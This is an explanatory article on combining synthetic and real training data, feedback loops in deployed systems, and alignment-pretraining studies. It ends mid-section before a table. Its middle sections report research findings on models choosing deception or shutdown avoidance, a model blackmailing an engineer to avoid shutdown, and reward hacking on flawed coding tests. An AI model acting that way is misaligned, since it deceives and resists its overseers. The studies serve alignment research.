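# Mixing Synthetic and Real-World Data in Fine-Tuning, and Learning from Deployed Systems

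## What synthetic data, real data and training schedules are

Synthetic data are training examples that a model, simulator or program produced. Real data are examples recorded from people, machines or events in the setting where the system will work. Many AI systems learn from both. A robot arm may practise grasping in a physics simulator before it handles real cups, and a chat assistant may learn from thousands of conversations in which another language model wrote the customer's messages.

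The distinction between synthetic and real data is not always clear. Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from a course on training language models, counts training data as synthetic if another AI model generated any part of it, so a real person's question with a machine-written answer is synthetic. The main reason to use synthetic data is its lower cost. Lambert puts the cost of one human judgment of which of two answers is better at $1 to $10 or more, and the same judgment from a language model at under a cent. Privacy is another reason. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, 2026), written at the payments company PayPal, explains that logs of real customer conversations contain personal details and payment credentials, and need extensive redaction before anyone can train on them.

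A drawback of synthetic data is the synthetic-real gap, meaning both the difference between synthetic and real conditions and the resulting loss of performance in real use.

### Three forms of fine-tuning

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the model to a task or a way of behaving. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides fine-tuning into three forms, which an example can illustrate. Suppose an online shop wants an assistant to handle returns, and a customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived broken. The assistant has to find the order, check the shop's policy, and then issue a refund or explain why it can't.

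In supervised fine-tuning, or imitation, the shop collects conversations that went well and trains the model to make the good replies more probable. The model learns the format, the tone and the usual order of steps. It sees no bad replies, so the examples don't show it what a mistake looks like.

Preference comparison supplies that missing information. The assistant drafts two replies to the customer with the headphones, a person or another model picks the better one, and training makes the assistant more likely to write replies like the preferred one. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which reply people would choose, then trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the compared pairs. It also saves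 work by generating no new replies during training, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers.

In reinforcement learning proper, the assistant works through the complaint many times, and each attempt earns a reward, a number that training tries to raise. The number may come from an automatic test (such as checking whether the right refund reached the order database), a judging model, or customers' reactions. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect which data went into a model, reports that current recipes typically involve all three forms.

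A shop can train a model to imitate last year's chat logs without holding any new conversations, but reinforcement learning needs a customer to reply and an order system to respond to commands thousands of times during training. Few shops would use their real customers for this, which is why so much of the work on synthetic data concerns simulated customers.

### What can be synthetic

A training example for the shop has four parts: the customer's request, the assistant's answer, the environment the assistant acts in (order records, refund tools, shipping systems) and a judgment of whether the interaction went well. Any of these can be synthetic while the others are real. In StateGen, the PayPal system, language models supply all four. One plays a customer with a set personality, one acts as the assistant, one imitates the company's software, and one scores the finished conversation. Synthetic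 data can differ from real data in any of the four parts, and the evidence for this gap varies by part.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly compared requests from people with requests from user simulators, which are models that play the human side of a conversation. The study had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, all talking to the same assistant, and then ran 31 simulators through the same tasks. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of messages from a simulator built on GPT-4o. People used polite wording in 15% of messages, and the GPT-4o simulator did so in 49%. Simulated customers also tended to give names and order numbers at once, where a person might write only that they need help with a return. The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with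 simulators. The participants were paid volunteers acting out a script, so customers with their own money at stake may differ from the simulators in further ways.

Some simulated customers get facts wrong as well as being too pleasant. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one in a telephone-support task who said a picture message had finally gone through, although the last check of the device had shown a failure. An assistant that trains on such customers can learn to close cases before the problem is fixed.

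Synthetic answers can be wrong. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), researchers had the language model GPT-3 write new tasks and their answers, filtered the results, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on what was left. A survey, *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*, reports that the model produced 52,000 instructions from 175 tasks that people had written. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions were valid but only 54% of the examples were correct in every part. The fine-tuned model still beat the original by 33% on a standard set of tasks. The researchers' explanation was that most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct, which is enough to teach a model to follow instructions. It would not be enough to teach the shop's refund rules. Models write far better now than GPT-3 did, and Lambert now judges that for imitation data, synthetic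 answers have largely won out over human ones.

*BehaviorPilot* (2026) describes roughly three options for the environment an assistant works in: connect it to real software, have a language model make up the software's responses, or build a small working imitation with its own database. Real services are faithful by definition. But accessible ones often give programs read-only access, and complex ones are expensive to deploy and keep stable, as *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) explains. Model-written responses are cheap but become inconsistent, so an order that exists in one turn may be missing in the next. StateGen counters this by keeping a record of the simulated company's current state, which every response has to match. A language model also maintains that record, and Khedar and colleagues warn that it may make mistakes in complicated updates.

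Training on synthetic data can still help models use real systems despite this gap. In *SynthTools*, Castellani, Ye and colleagues (2025) generated 73,883 tools entirely with language models and trained models of several sizes on tasks that used them. Scores rose on several tests of tool use, including tests with real services. They conclude that such skills may transfer to some real environments.

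A gap is hardest to notice in the judgment, because developers use the judgment to check everything else. Zhou and colleagues asked people and the model GPT-5.1 to rate the same conversations. The model rated the assistant higher than people did on being humanlike and on willingness to use it again, but slightly lower on whether it completed the task. An automatic check, which compared the final state of the database with the expected one, did no better. People rated 71% of the conversations that failed the check as successes, and a third of those that passed as failures or only partial successes. Other researchers have since found faulty tasks and checks in this benchmark, which may account for some of the disagreement.

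StateGen's conversations average 9.66 out of 10 for avoiding invented tool results, but the score comes from the system's own judging model, which Khedar and colleagues had not yet calibrated against human ratings. Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while model judgments are consistent but biased. More data averages out noise but does not remove bias.

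### Shares and schedules

A developer who has both kinds of data must decide how much of each to use and in what order. The synthetic share, s, is the fraction of training examples that are synthetic, and the real share is 1 − s. A training set of 900 simulated conversations and 100 recorded ones has s = 0.9. Developers can also give some examples more weight than others. If each recorded conversation counts nine times as much as a simulated one in the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), the two kinds have equal total weight, and the synthetic share by weight is 0.5. A share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to examples or to weight.

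Joint training, which roboticists call co-training, mixes synthetic and real data throughout. Two-stage training uses synthetic data first, then real data alone. A progressive schedule lowers the synthetic share during training, in steps or continuously by a formula. The table splits a training run into ten equal steps. Half of all the examples in each row are synthetic, so the rows differ only in the order of the examples.

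| Training step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-stage training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Progressive schedule | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Interest in the order of training data goes back to *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009), which trained a small network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, starting with only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network made the fewest errors when these easier shapes filled the first half of the allowed training time, and it beat a network trained on both sets mixed together. A program drew all the images, so the experiment compared easy data with hard data, not synthetic with real. In robotics, *Domain Randomization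 for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) trained an object detector purely on simulated images (s = 1). Their random, unrealistic textures were meant to make the real world look like one more variation, and the detector located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. For language models, later work followed the method of *Self-Instruct*. The Alpaca project soon took the same 175 starting tasks, had a stronger OpenAI model generate 52,000 examples from them, and reported a cost of under $500.

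### How a deployed model shapes its own data

Once the shop's assistant is answering customers, it influences the data its next version will learn from. This feedback loop can run through customers' reactions, the text the model produces, or changes in how people behave.

Customer reactions enter the feedback loop when the shop turns each thumbs-up or repeat complaint into a numerical reward. Training then makes the assistant do more of whatever raised the reward. If customers respond well to quick refunds and warm apologies, the next version will offer more of both, whether or not the policy allows the refund. Recommender systems had this loop before chat assistants did. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes systems that record how long a user looks at a piece of content and use that time in later recommendations. Because the system selected the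 content, the viewing time reflects its earlier selections as well as the user's taste.

A model's outputs can also come back as training text. People post machine-written product descriptions, articles and answers online, and developers collect web pages to train new models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 5.1 million pages and corrected for the error rates of the detection tools. It estimated that in August 2026 about 24% of the pages a web crawler can reach contained text that a language model had written or edited. That share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It is 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links and 11.6% on the most central ones, so the amount of this text that developers collect depends on which sites they use. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) showed that retraining on such text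 can make a model more useful and amplify its biases at the same time. Over many generations, it can also lead to model collapse, a loss of diversity and accuracy.

Finally, people behave differently when they are dealing with a model. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that customers sent to human agents with messages sent to chatbots. The messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but were no more informative. So a company that trains its first chatbot on old chats between customers and staff is using real data from before the chatbot changed how customers write.

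Zhang and Yu tested a remedy on a model that identifies what a customer wants. They took 13,000 messages to human agents and had a language model rewrite each one twice, once curtly and once very formally. Training on the originals and both sets of rewrites, so that about two thirds of the data was synthetic, improved accuracy on real chatbot messages by 2.9% relative to training on the originals alone. Training only on the curt rewrites lowered accuracy by 2.6%, even though they looked most like what people send to chatbots. The combined set was also about three times as large as the others, so its variety may not fully explain the improvement.

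In other fields the changes go beyond style. A model's forecasts can alter what they forecast, an effect researchers call "performative prediction." *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews the work on it. If a bank's model rates an applicant as risky, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which can help cause a default. The bank also doesn't learn whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, because its records cover only the loans it made. In hospitals, a prediction can instead help prevent the outcome it forecasts. A model flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge, staff arrange extra care, and the patient stays well. The records show that the patient did not come back, so a new model trained on them without information about the extra care will rate similar patients as safe to send home without it.

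## A proposal to raise models on synthetic data before they meet the real world

Developers who train on records of real use have to take the records as they are, including any effects an earlier model had on them. In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge described an alternative in which developers choose nearly everything a model learns from. They would train the model on a planned curriculum of synthetic text, test it in a simulated world, and accustom it to the real one in a last phase of fine-tuning. This was partly a forecast, since Millidge expected that in the long run models would rarely or never see real human data before that last phase.

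### A planned upbringing

Developers would first generate a curriculum of synthetic text. By 2024, strong models had become cheap enough to run that developers could generate text on the scale of pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training. Small models had already improved by learning from text that larger ones wrote. Millidge considers most web text junk. Generated text can be cleaner, and it can cover things people seldom write down, such as every step of their reasoning. If developers let the generating model search and plan at length, it can also produce better text than it normally would. They can then train the next model to reach those results directly.

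Developers design the process that generates the text, so they can audit it. They also know how difficult each text is, whereas they would have to estimate the difficulty of a web page. This makes it easy to teach simple things before hard ones, as Bengio and colleagues did with their shapes.

Developers could also leave out information that would help someone do harm. Users can sometimes "jailbreak" a model by finding a prompt that gets it to do what it was trained to refuse. Millidge argues that this works because fine-tuning only covers up what the model learned earlier, so a model that was never trained on dangerous material could not produce it. An attacker could train the model further on such material, but would need to have it already. The argument is weaker for dangerous knowledge that a capable model could work out from the chemistry or programming it needs. To teach values, developers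 would write many examples of good conduct in varied circumstances, test the model in new situations and revise the data where the model went wrong.

Before release, the developers would put the model in a simulated world and check whether it could copy itself, act without supervision or manipulate people. The last phase, training on real data, would come only after these checks. Millidge concedes that such models would be "incredibly sheltered", with little or no experience of how messy the world is. He only briefly mentions the phase meant to fix this, and doesn't specify how much real data it needs or how developers would know that it had worked.

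### The case for learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, also think that human data is running out as a source of progress, but they want models to interact with the real world much earlier. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data will soon fall behind the model it trains. They think the data has to improve as the model does, and that a model can get such data by acting and learning from what happens.

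They also want the reward to come from results. For example, a health assistant might follow someone's sleep and resting heart rate for months and be rewarded when they improve. If an expert rated the advice in advance, the assistant could never learn a good strategy that the expert underrated. Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. It was the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

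AlphaProof's proofs are synthetic data too, since a program produced them. Millidge describes much the same loop, in which a model generates answers, keeps the good ones and learns from them. He disagrees with Silver and Sutton mainly about when systems should learn from the real world. Silver and Sutton want them to do so for as long as they operate, and point out that earlier programs mastered chess, Go and poker in simulators but didn't go on to handle open-ended problems with unclear rewards. Some companies already take steps in this direction. Meta has trained chatbots on recorded conversations with users, and Cursor retrains its coding models on users' reactions.

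Learning this way gives up much of the control that Millidge wants, because nobody can audit experience that a system has not yet had. Silver and Sutton accept that people would have fewer chances to intervene when a system acts alone for long periods, and that its reasoning may be harder to interpret. They also expect systems to notice when they are causing distress and change their behavior, and users' feedback to gradually correct a badly chosen reward. Neither Millidge nor Silver and Sutton report an experiment comparing this approach with a synthetic curriculum.

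### Experiments with documents about well-behaved AI

The closest experiments test Millidge's idea about values by adding synthetic documents to ordinary web text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a small language model from scratch. Each was trained on about 500 billion tokens (pieces of words) in pretraining, then on about 50 billion higher-quality tokens in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Two versions also received synthetic articles, stories and research papers in which an AI system faces a difficult choice. The AI behaves well in one version's documents and badly in the other's. These documents made up about 1% of the text, so the synthetic share was s = 0.01.

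The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between a well-behaved action and a harmful one, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers had used them to generate the synthetic documents. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of harmful choices before any fine-tuning.

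| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The results on the textbook questions show that the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples, which is relevant to Millidge's plan to remove examples of bad conduct. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it, and the model trained on filtered text had rarely seen an AI face such a choice. Filtering has more support as a way to remove dangerous technical knowledge, since Tice and colleagues cite earlier work in which strict filtering kept models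 from learning about chosen topics.

All four models then went through the same post-training (the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant), which used example conversations and preference comparisons. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training data included text about well-behaved AI.

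Adding the documents only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of base training, gave most of the benefit of including them from the start, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. Tice and colleagues also tried adding them in a final stretch of 1 billion tokens, half of it synthetic (s = 0.5). After post-training, that model chose the harmful action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. The drawback was a drop of 2 to 4 percentage points in average scores on seven tests of ability.

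However, choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. Tice and colleagues could train most versions only once, and their post-training did not include the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a stronger model and in more realistic situations. The researchers made three copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens) and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI, with no other text mixed in, so s = 1 during this stage. They didn't train the third copy on either set. They then trained all three to reason, using imitation and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding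 and question-answering tasks. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or exaggerate the effect of the documents.

On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than in the earlier study. But across seven chat tests, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations, the model trained on text about good AI and the one trained on text about bad AI usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the model trained on text about bad AI did better than the one trained on text about good AI. On tasks where the models used tools or could cheat on impossible coding problems, their average scores did not differ significantly.

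The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may simply make the model more alert to questions of good and bad conduct. They call the results preliminary and note that they tried only one kind of document, at one point in training, and may have used too few.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, a study at Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) got better results with different documents. They wrote synthetic documents about the company's "constitution", which sets out the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. They added stories about AI systems that act on those values, often including the character's reasons. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, this training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has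 used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

That later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's later training rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. The documents also differed, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their method to stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating.

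### Whether models will notice that the documents are synthetic

A forum post, *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, argues that this approach may work on today's models but fail on more capable ones. Nothing else in the training data refers to the invented articles and stories, and language models are good at telling where a text came from. A capable model might therefore recognise them as fabricated and treat them differently from documents about the real world. The post warns that the model could then come to resemble the child in fiction who turns against its parents after discovering that they lied about the outside world. The post describes this as speculative.

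One commenter replied that developers don't need to deceive the model, since they can tell it during training that the stories are synthetic and what they are for. The post's author agreed that this would take little effort and be worthwhile. Another commenter doubted that a model would be aware of its situation while it was still being trained on the documents. The commenter argued that by the time it was aware, it would also have learned from synthetic text written for many other purposes, and would have no obvious reason to object to these documents more than the rest. The author answered that most of that other text teaches skills, whereas these documents appear to describe the world.

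The best evidence in the exchange comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught false facts to a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of web pages (s = 0.5). It made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them consistent and direct. Larger models learned the false facts at least as well as smaller ones.

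But when challenged, the model often abandoned facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. It also represented these facts internally differently from things it had learned normally. The post's author thinks the same could happen with synthetic documents about AI as models learn more about the world. The author also notes that Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text, against about 20 million for each of these facts.

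These results weaken the claim that models discount synthetic text, but they don't show how a model would react if it worked out why its developers wrote the text. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (Herd, 2026) suggests that the outcome depends on how well the lesson fits the rest of the training. A model that has learned to seek power in thousands of tasks, and then learns to describe itself as a helpful assistant, may conclude that the description is wrong. Millidge's models would face a version of this problem because they would have little real data to compare their curriculum with until the last phase, when they would meet many differences at once.

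### What has to be true for the proposal to work

Millidge's plan can work only if synthetic training gives a model a sound start, real data can later close the synthetic-real gap, and contact with the real world doesn't undo what the curriculum taught.

The experiments with documents about AI give some support to the idea of a sound start, although their models were also trained on hundreds of billions of words from the web. They don't test whether real data can close the gap, because none of them compared a model before and after it learned from real use.

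Two other studies bear on whether later training undoes earlier lessons. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking, or earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, as an acceptable way to find faults in training tasks. The model came to endorse this view, even when challenged. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating. It learned to cheat and began to behave badly in unrelated situations, more so than a model not trained on the documents.

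Synthetic documents did steer what a model learned later in another experiment, where they linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model had no prior reason to associate with it. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents are better at creating new associations than at overriding old ones. This favours starting with synthetic data, because a model trained on it first would have fewer old associations to override. However, the real data in the last phase could still introduce such associations.

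Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that very little later data can reverse what a model learned earlier. They invented a job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a charter of rules for assigning crews fairly. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When tested on cases where the fair choice was not the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour the cheapest crew over the fair one. The resulting model followed the charter only 13% of the time, yet in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

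The other 98% of the examples gave no hint about which motive to follow, which helps explain why the remaining 2% had such a large effect. But the charter's influence also weakened when 10% of the examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. The job is fictional, and most results come from a single training run. Records of real use would contain such conflicts too, because staff sometimes break their company's rules. A developer who only asked the model about its values might not notice that those values had stopped guiding its actions.

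## How many real examples a fine-tuning mixture needs

In the experiment with trading voyages, changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples undid most of what the model had learned from synthetic documents. A similarly small share of human examples can help a lot when the rest of a training set is synthetic. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) showed this for fact verification, where a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and question answering, where it answers a question about a passage.

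They had GPT-3.5 write new claims, or new questions and answers, about the passages in eight existing datasets. Each request included three of the human examples, so even the fully synthetic sets depended partly on human data. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on training sets of constant size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones. The table gives the results for the four question-answering datasets in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely an answer's wording matches the human answer.

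| Synthetic share | CoQA | FairytaleQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
| 0.25 | 44.1 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 67.2 |
| 0.5 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 63.1 |
| 0.75 | 46.4 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 67.4 |
| 0.9 | 44.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 71.0 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 62.1 |

Up to s = 0.9, the scores change little or fluctuate without a clear trend. All four then drop when the last human examples are removed. Fact verification follows much the same curve.

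Ashok and May looked more closely at mixtures that were almost entirely synthetic, using 5,000 training examples for most datasets. Replacing 125 synthetic examples with human ones (s = 0.975) raised the average score over three runs from 19.1 to 38.4 on CoQA and from 59.6 to 69.5 on ROPES, but by only about 2 points on QAConv. The pattern also held for fine-tuned models of other sizes and for synthetic data written by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 1,000 training examples, the results were noisier, and in a minority of cases the human examples didn't help.

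Part of the drop may reflect style more than ability, because GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers than people did and BLEU gives correct but wordy answers low scores. Ashok and May also trained on some fact-verification datasets and tested on a different one. Accuracy still fell as the synthetic share rose, for example from 83% to 76% on the FEVER dataset, but without a sudden drop at the end. So a few human examples seem to help most when they come from the same source as the test and can show the model that source's conventions.

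Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would raise scores as much as 200 human ones. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the scores of purely synthetic training sets of different sizes, then found where it reached the score produced by the 200 human examples. On WANLI, one of the fact-verification datasets, the estimate was more than 17,000 synthetic examples, or about 85 for each human one. At the prices Lambert gives for preference judgments, the synthetic examples would still be slightly cheaper. On FairytaleQA, the estimate averaged about 280,000. Ashok and May treat that number as a sign that human data may allow scores that synthetic data alone can't reach, rather than as a literal estimate.

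### Why later studies found different limits

Later studies differ on how much synthetic data is safe, partly because some replace real data with it and others add it to the real data. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches with models of 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the total kept at 20,000 to 22,000 examples, replacing even 10% of the real ones raised the loss on real test data. Loss reflects small changes in the probability a model gives to the right words, even when its answers stay the same. This may be why Ashok and May, who scored the models' answers instead, saw little harm at much higher shares of synthetic data.

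Zhu and colleagues then kept about 2,000 real examples and added synthetic ones. This improved answers to questions about long texts, although the 1-billion-parameter model got worse again when the synthetic share reached about 80%. On a task of completing short stories, performance declined as the synthetic share grew. The synthetic questions and answers were statistically close to the real ones, but the synthetic stories differed from real stories even in typical length.

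The two designs suit different decisions. A company that can pay people to write 20,000 examples wants to know what it would lose by generating some of them instead. A company with 2,000 examples and no way to get more wants to know whether generated ones would help at all.

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on data that was 0 to 50% synthetic. Results held up to a synthetic share of 20% and clearly worsened from 30%. At 30%, a model with 6.9 billion parameters fell from 24.1% to 19.3% on school mathematics, but only from 68.2 to 65.1 on reading comprehension.

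In this study each model wrote its own synthetic data, and the researchers deliberately left the mistakes in. A model that solves only a quarter of the test problems is likely to write many wrong solutions and then learn from them. In reading comprehension, the passage limits how wrong an answer can be, as it did in Ashok and May's synthetic data. The exact thresholds are not very reliable, because Du and colleagues give two different mathematics scores, 19.3% and 23.8%, for the same model at the same share.

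For some tasks, a fully synthetic set can also work better than a fully real one. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) compared equal amounts of original and synthetic data and found that small models learned much more from the synthetic set, probably because the teacher model's answers were better formatted and showed step-by-step reasoning, which the original answers often lacked.

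Pretraining differs again because its real data are ordinary web pages, not examples of the task. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. Web text rephrased by another model worked best when it made up about 30% of the training data, though their finer search tested no shares between 20% and 50%. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text alone. Newly generated textbook chapters worked best at shares below 5% in the smaller training runs.

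*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found lower best shares for pretraining, about 0.125 for a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.25 for one with 6 billion. Its explanation is that real web text is better, but a model gains less from each pass over the same pages, so at some point synthetic text adds more than another repetition. Neither result gives a rule for fine-tuning, because a rephrased web page may well be cleaner than the original, whereas a good human example of a task already shows what the developer wants.

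### A worked example

A simple calculation shows why the best share depends on how much real data there is. Suppose the online shop wants to know the average number of messages customers send in a complaint. The number has a variance of 16, so a complaint typically differs from the average by about 4 messages. The shop has records of n real complaints and a simulator whose average is off by 2 messages. The simulator costs almost nothing to run, so the shop can measure its average exactly, but running it more doesn't remove the 2-message error.

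The shop combines the two averages, giving the simulator's a weight of s and the real one a weight of 1 − s. The expected squared error of the result is

error = s² · 4 + (1 − s)² · 16/n

The first term is the simulator's squared bias, 2² = 4, scaled by its weight. The second is the variance of an average of n complaints, which shrinks as n grows. Raising s increases the bias and reduces the variance. The error is lowest at s = 4/(n + 4), where it equals 16/(n + 4).

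| Real complaints (n) | Error with real data alone | Error at s = 0.5 | Best s | Error at best s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate | no estimate | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 16 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

An equal mixture halves the error from 4 to 2 when there are four real complaints, but raises it from 0.16 to 1.04 when there are 100. The error rises because the average of 100 real complaints is already precise, and the mixture still gives half the weight to a synthetic estimate that is off by 2.

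Real data alone would also have an error of 16/(n + 4) if the shop had four more complaints, so the simulator is worth exactly four real complaints. Running it longer doesn't change this, because more simulation only measures the wrong average more precisely. The simulator therefore helps a shop with no real complaints much more than a shop with 100. For the same reason, the first real complaints reduce the error most. The first four cut it from 4 to 2, while going from 100 to 104 lowers it by less than 0.01.

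*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found a similar limit in models fine-tuned to classify text in many languages. Human and synthetic data were about equally useful up to 100 examples. Beyond that, adding human examples kept improving results, while the gains from synthetic ones levelled off.

The calculation doesn't fully explain Ashok and May's sudden drop. If a model simply pooled its examples, 125 human ones in 5,000 would get a weight of 0.025, and the error in the shop's example would fall only from 4 to 3.8, compared with about 0.12 at the best weight. The real models improved much more than pooling would suggest, so they probably weren't averaging the two kinds of data. A model may learn from a few human examples how long an answer should be, or how strong the evidence for a claim must be, and apply that to everything it learned from the synthetic ones.

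In more realistic models of learning, the best amount of synthetic data does grow with the amount of real data, but more slowly. In *Beyond Real Data*, Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2025) analysed kernel regression, a standard way of fitting a curve to data, and found that the error first falls and then rises as the synthetic share grows. The best number of synthetic examples is roughly proportional to the number of real ones raised to a power between 0.75 and 0.78. With 16 times as much real data, the best amount of synthetic data is only eight or nine times as large, so the best synthetic share goes down. The best share also depends on the gap between synthetic and real data. If there were no gap, more synthetic data would always help.

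### Measurements in speech and images

Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning*, measured the fall in variance directly in speech recognition. They fine-tuned a recogniser on a handful of real recordings, either alone or with 500 synthetic ones, and repeated each test seven times. With only three real recordings of Indian English, the results depended heavily on which three they had picked, and the word error rate (roughly, the percentage of words the system gets wrong) had a standard deviation of 3.11 points between runs. Adding the synthetic speech cut the standard deviation to 0.49 points and lowered the average error rate from 19.5% to 16.8%. But real data alone did better from about eight recordings onwards for Indian English, and from about 25 for Korean English.

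The recogniser improved nearly as much when the researchers made the synthetic accents by replacing sounds at random instead of imitating the real accent. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, found that extra data can reduce error even when it is unrelated to the task. They connect this to Stein's paradox, a statistical result about estimating three or more averages at once. Pulling all the estimates partway towards a fixed point, even an arbitrary one, lowers their total expected error because it dampens the noise. The benefit depends on giving the extra data the right weight.

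In *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have*, Kumar, Labrak and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with recorded calls to a bank. They trained a speech recogniser by reinforcement learning, with a reward for accurate transcripts. With 54 hours of synthetic speech alone, the error rate was 22.1%. Adding 5 hours of real speech reduced it to 15.5%, and adding 54 hours instead reduced it to 12.6%, so the first 5 hours gave about 70% of the improvement. However, 54 hours of real speech alone gave 10.8%, so the equal mixture did worse than real data alone, as it did for the shop with 100 complaints.

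More synthetic speech could also raise the error rate when real speech was scarce. With one hour of real calls, 25 hours of synthetic speech gave an error rate of 16.8%, but all 54 hours gave 20.3%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the extra synthetic speech outweighed the hour of real speech.

The number of examples that counts as "a few" varies greatly between tasks. Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition*, trained three models to read drawings of molecules, using about 496,000 images each time. The synthetic images were computer drawings, some artificially degraded, and the real ones came from patents, journals and collections of hand-drawn structures. The table shows the percentage of real drawings each model read correctly.

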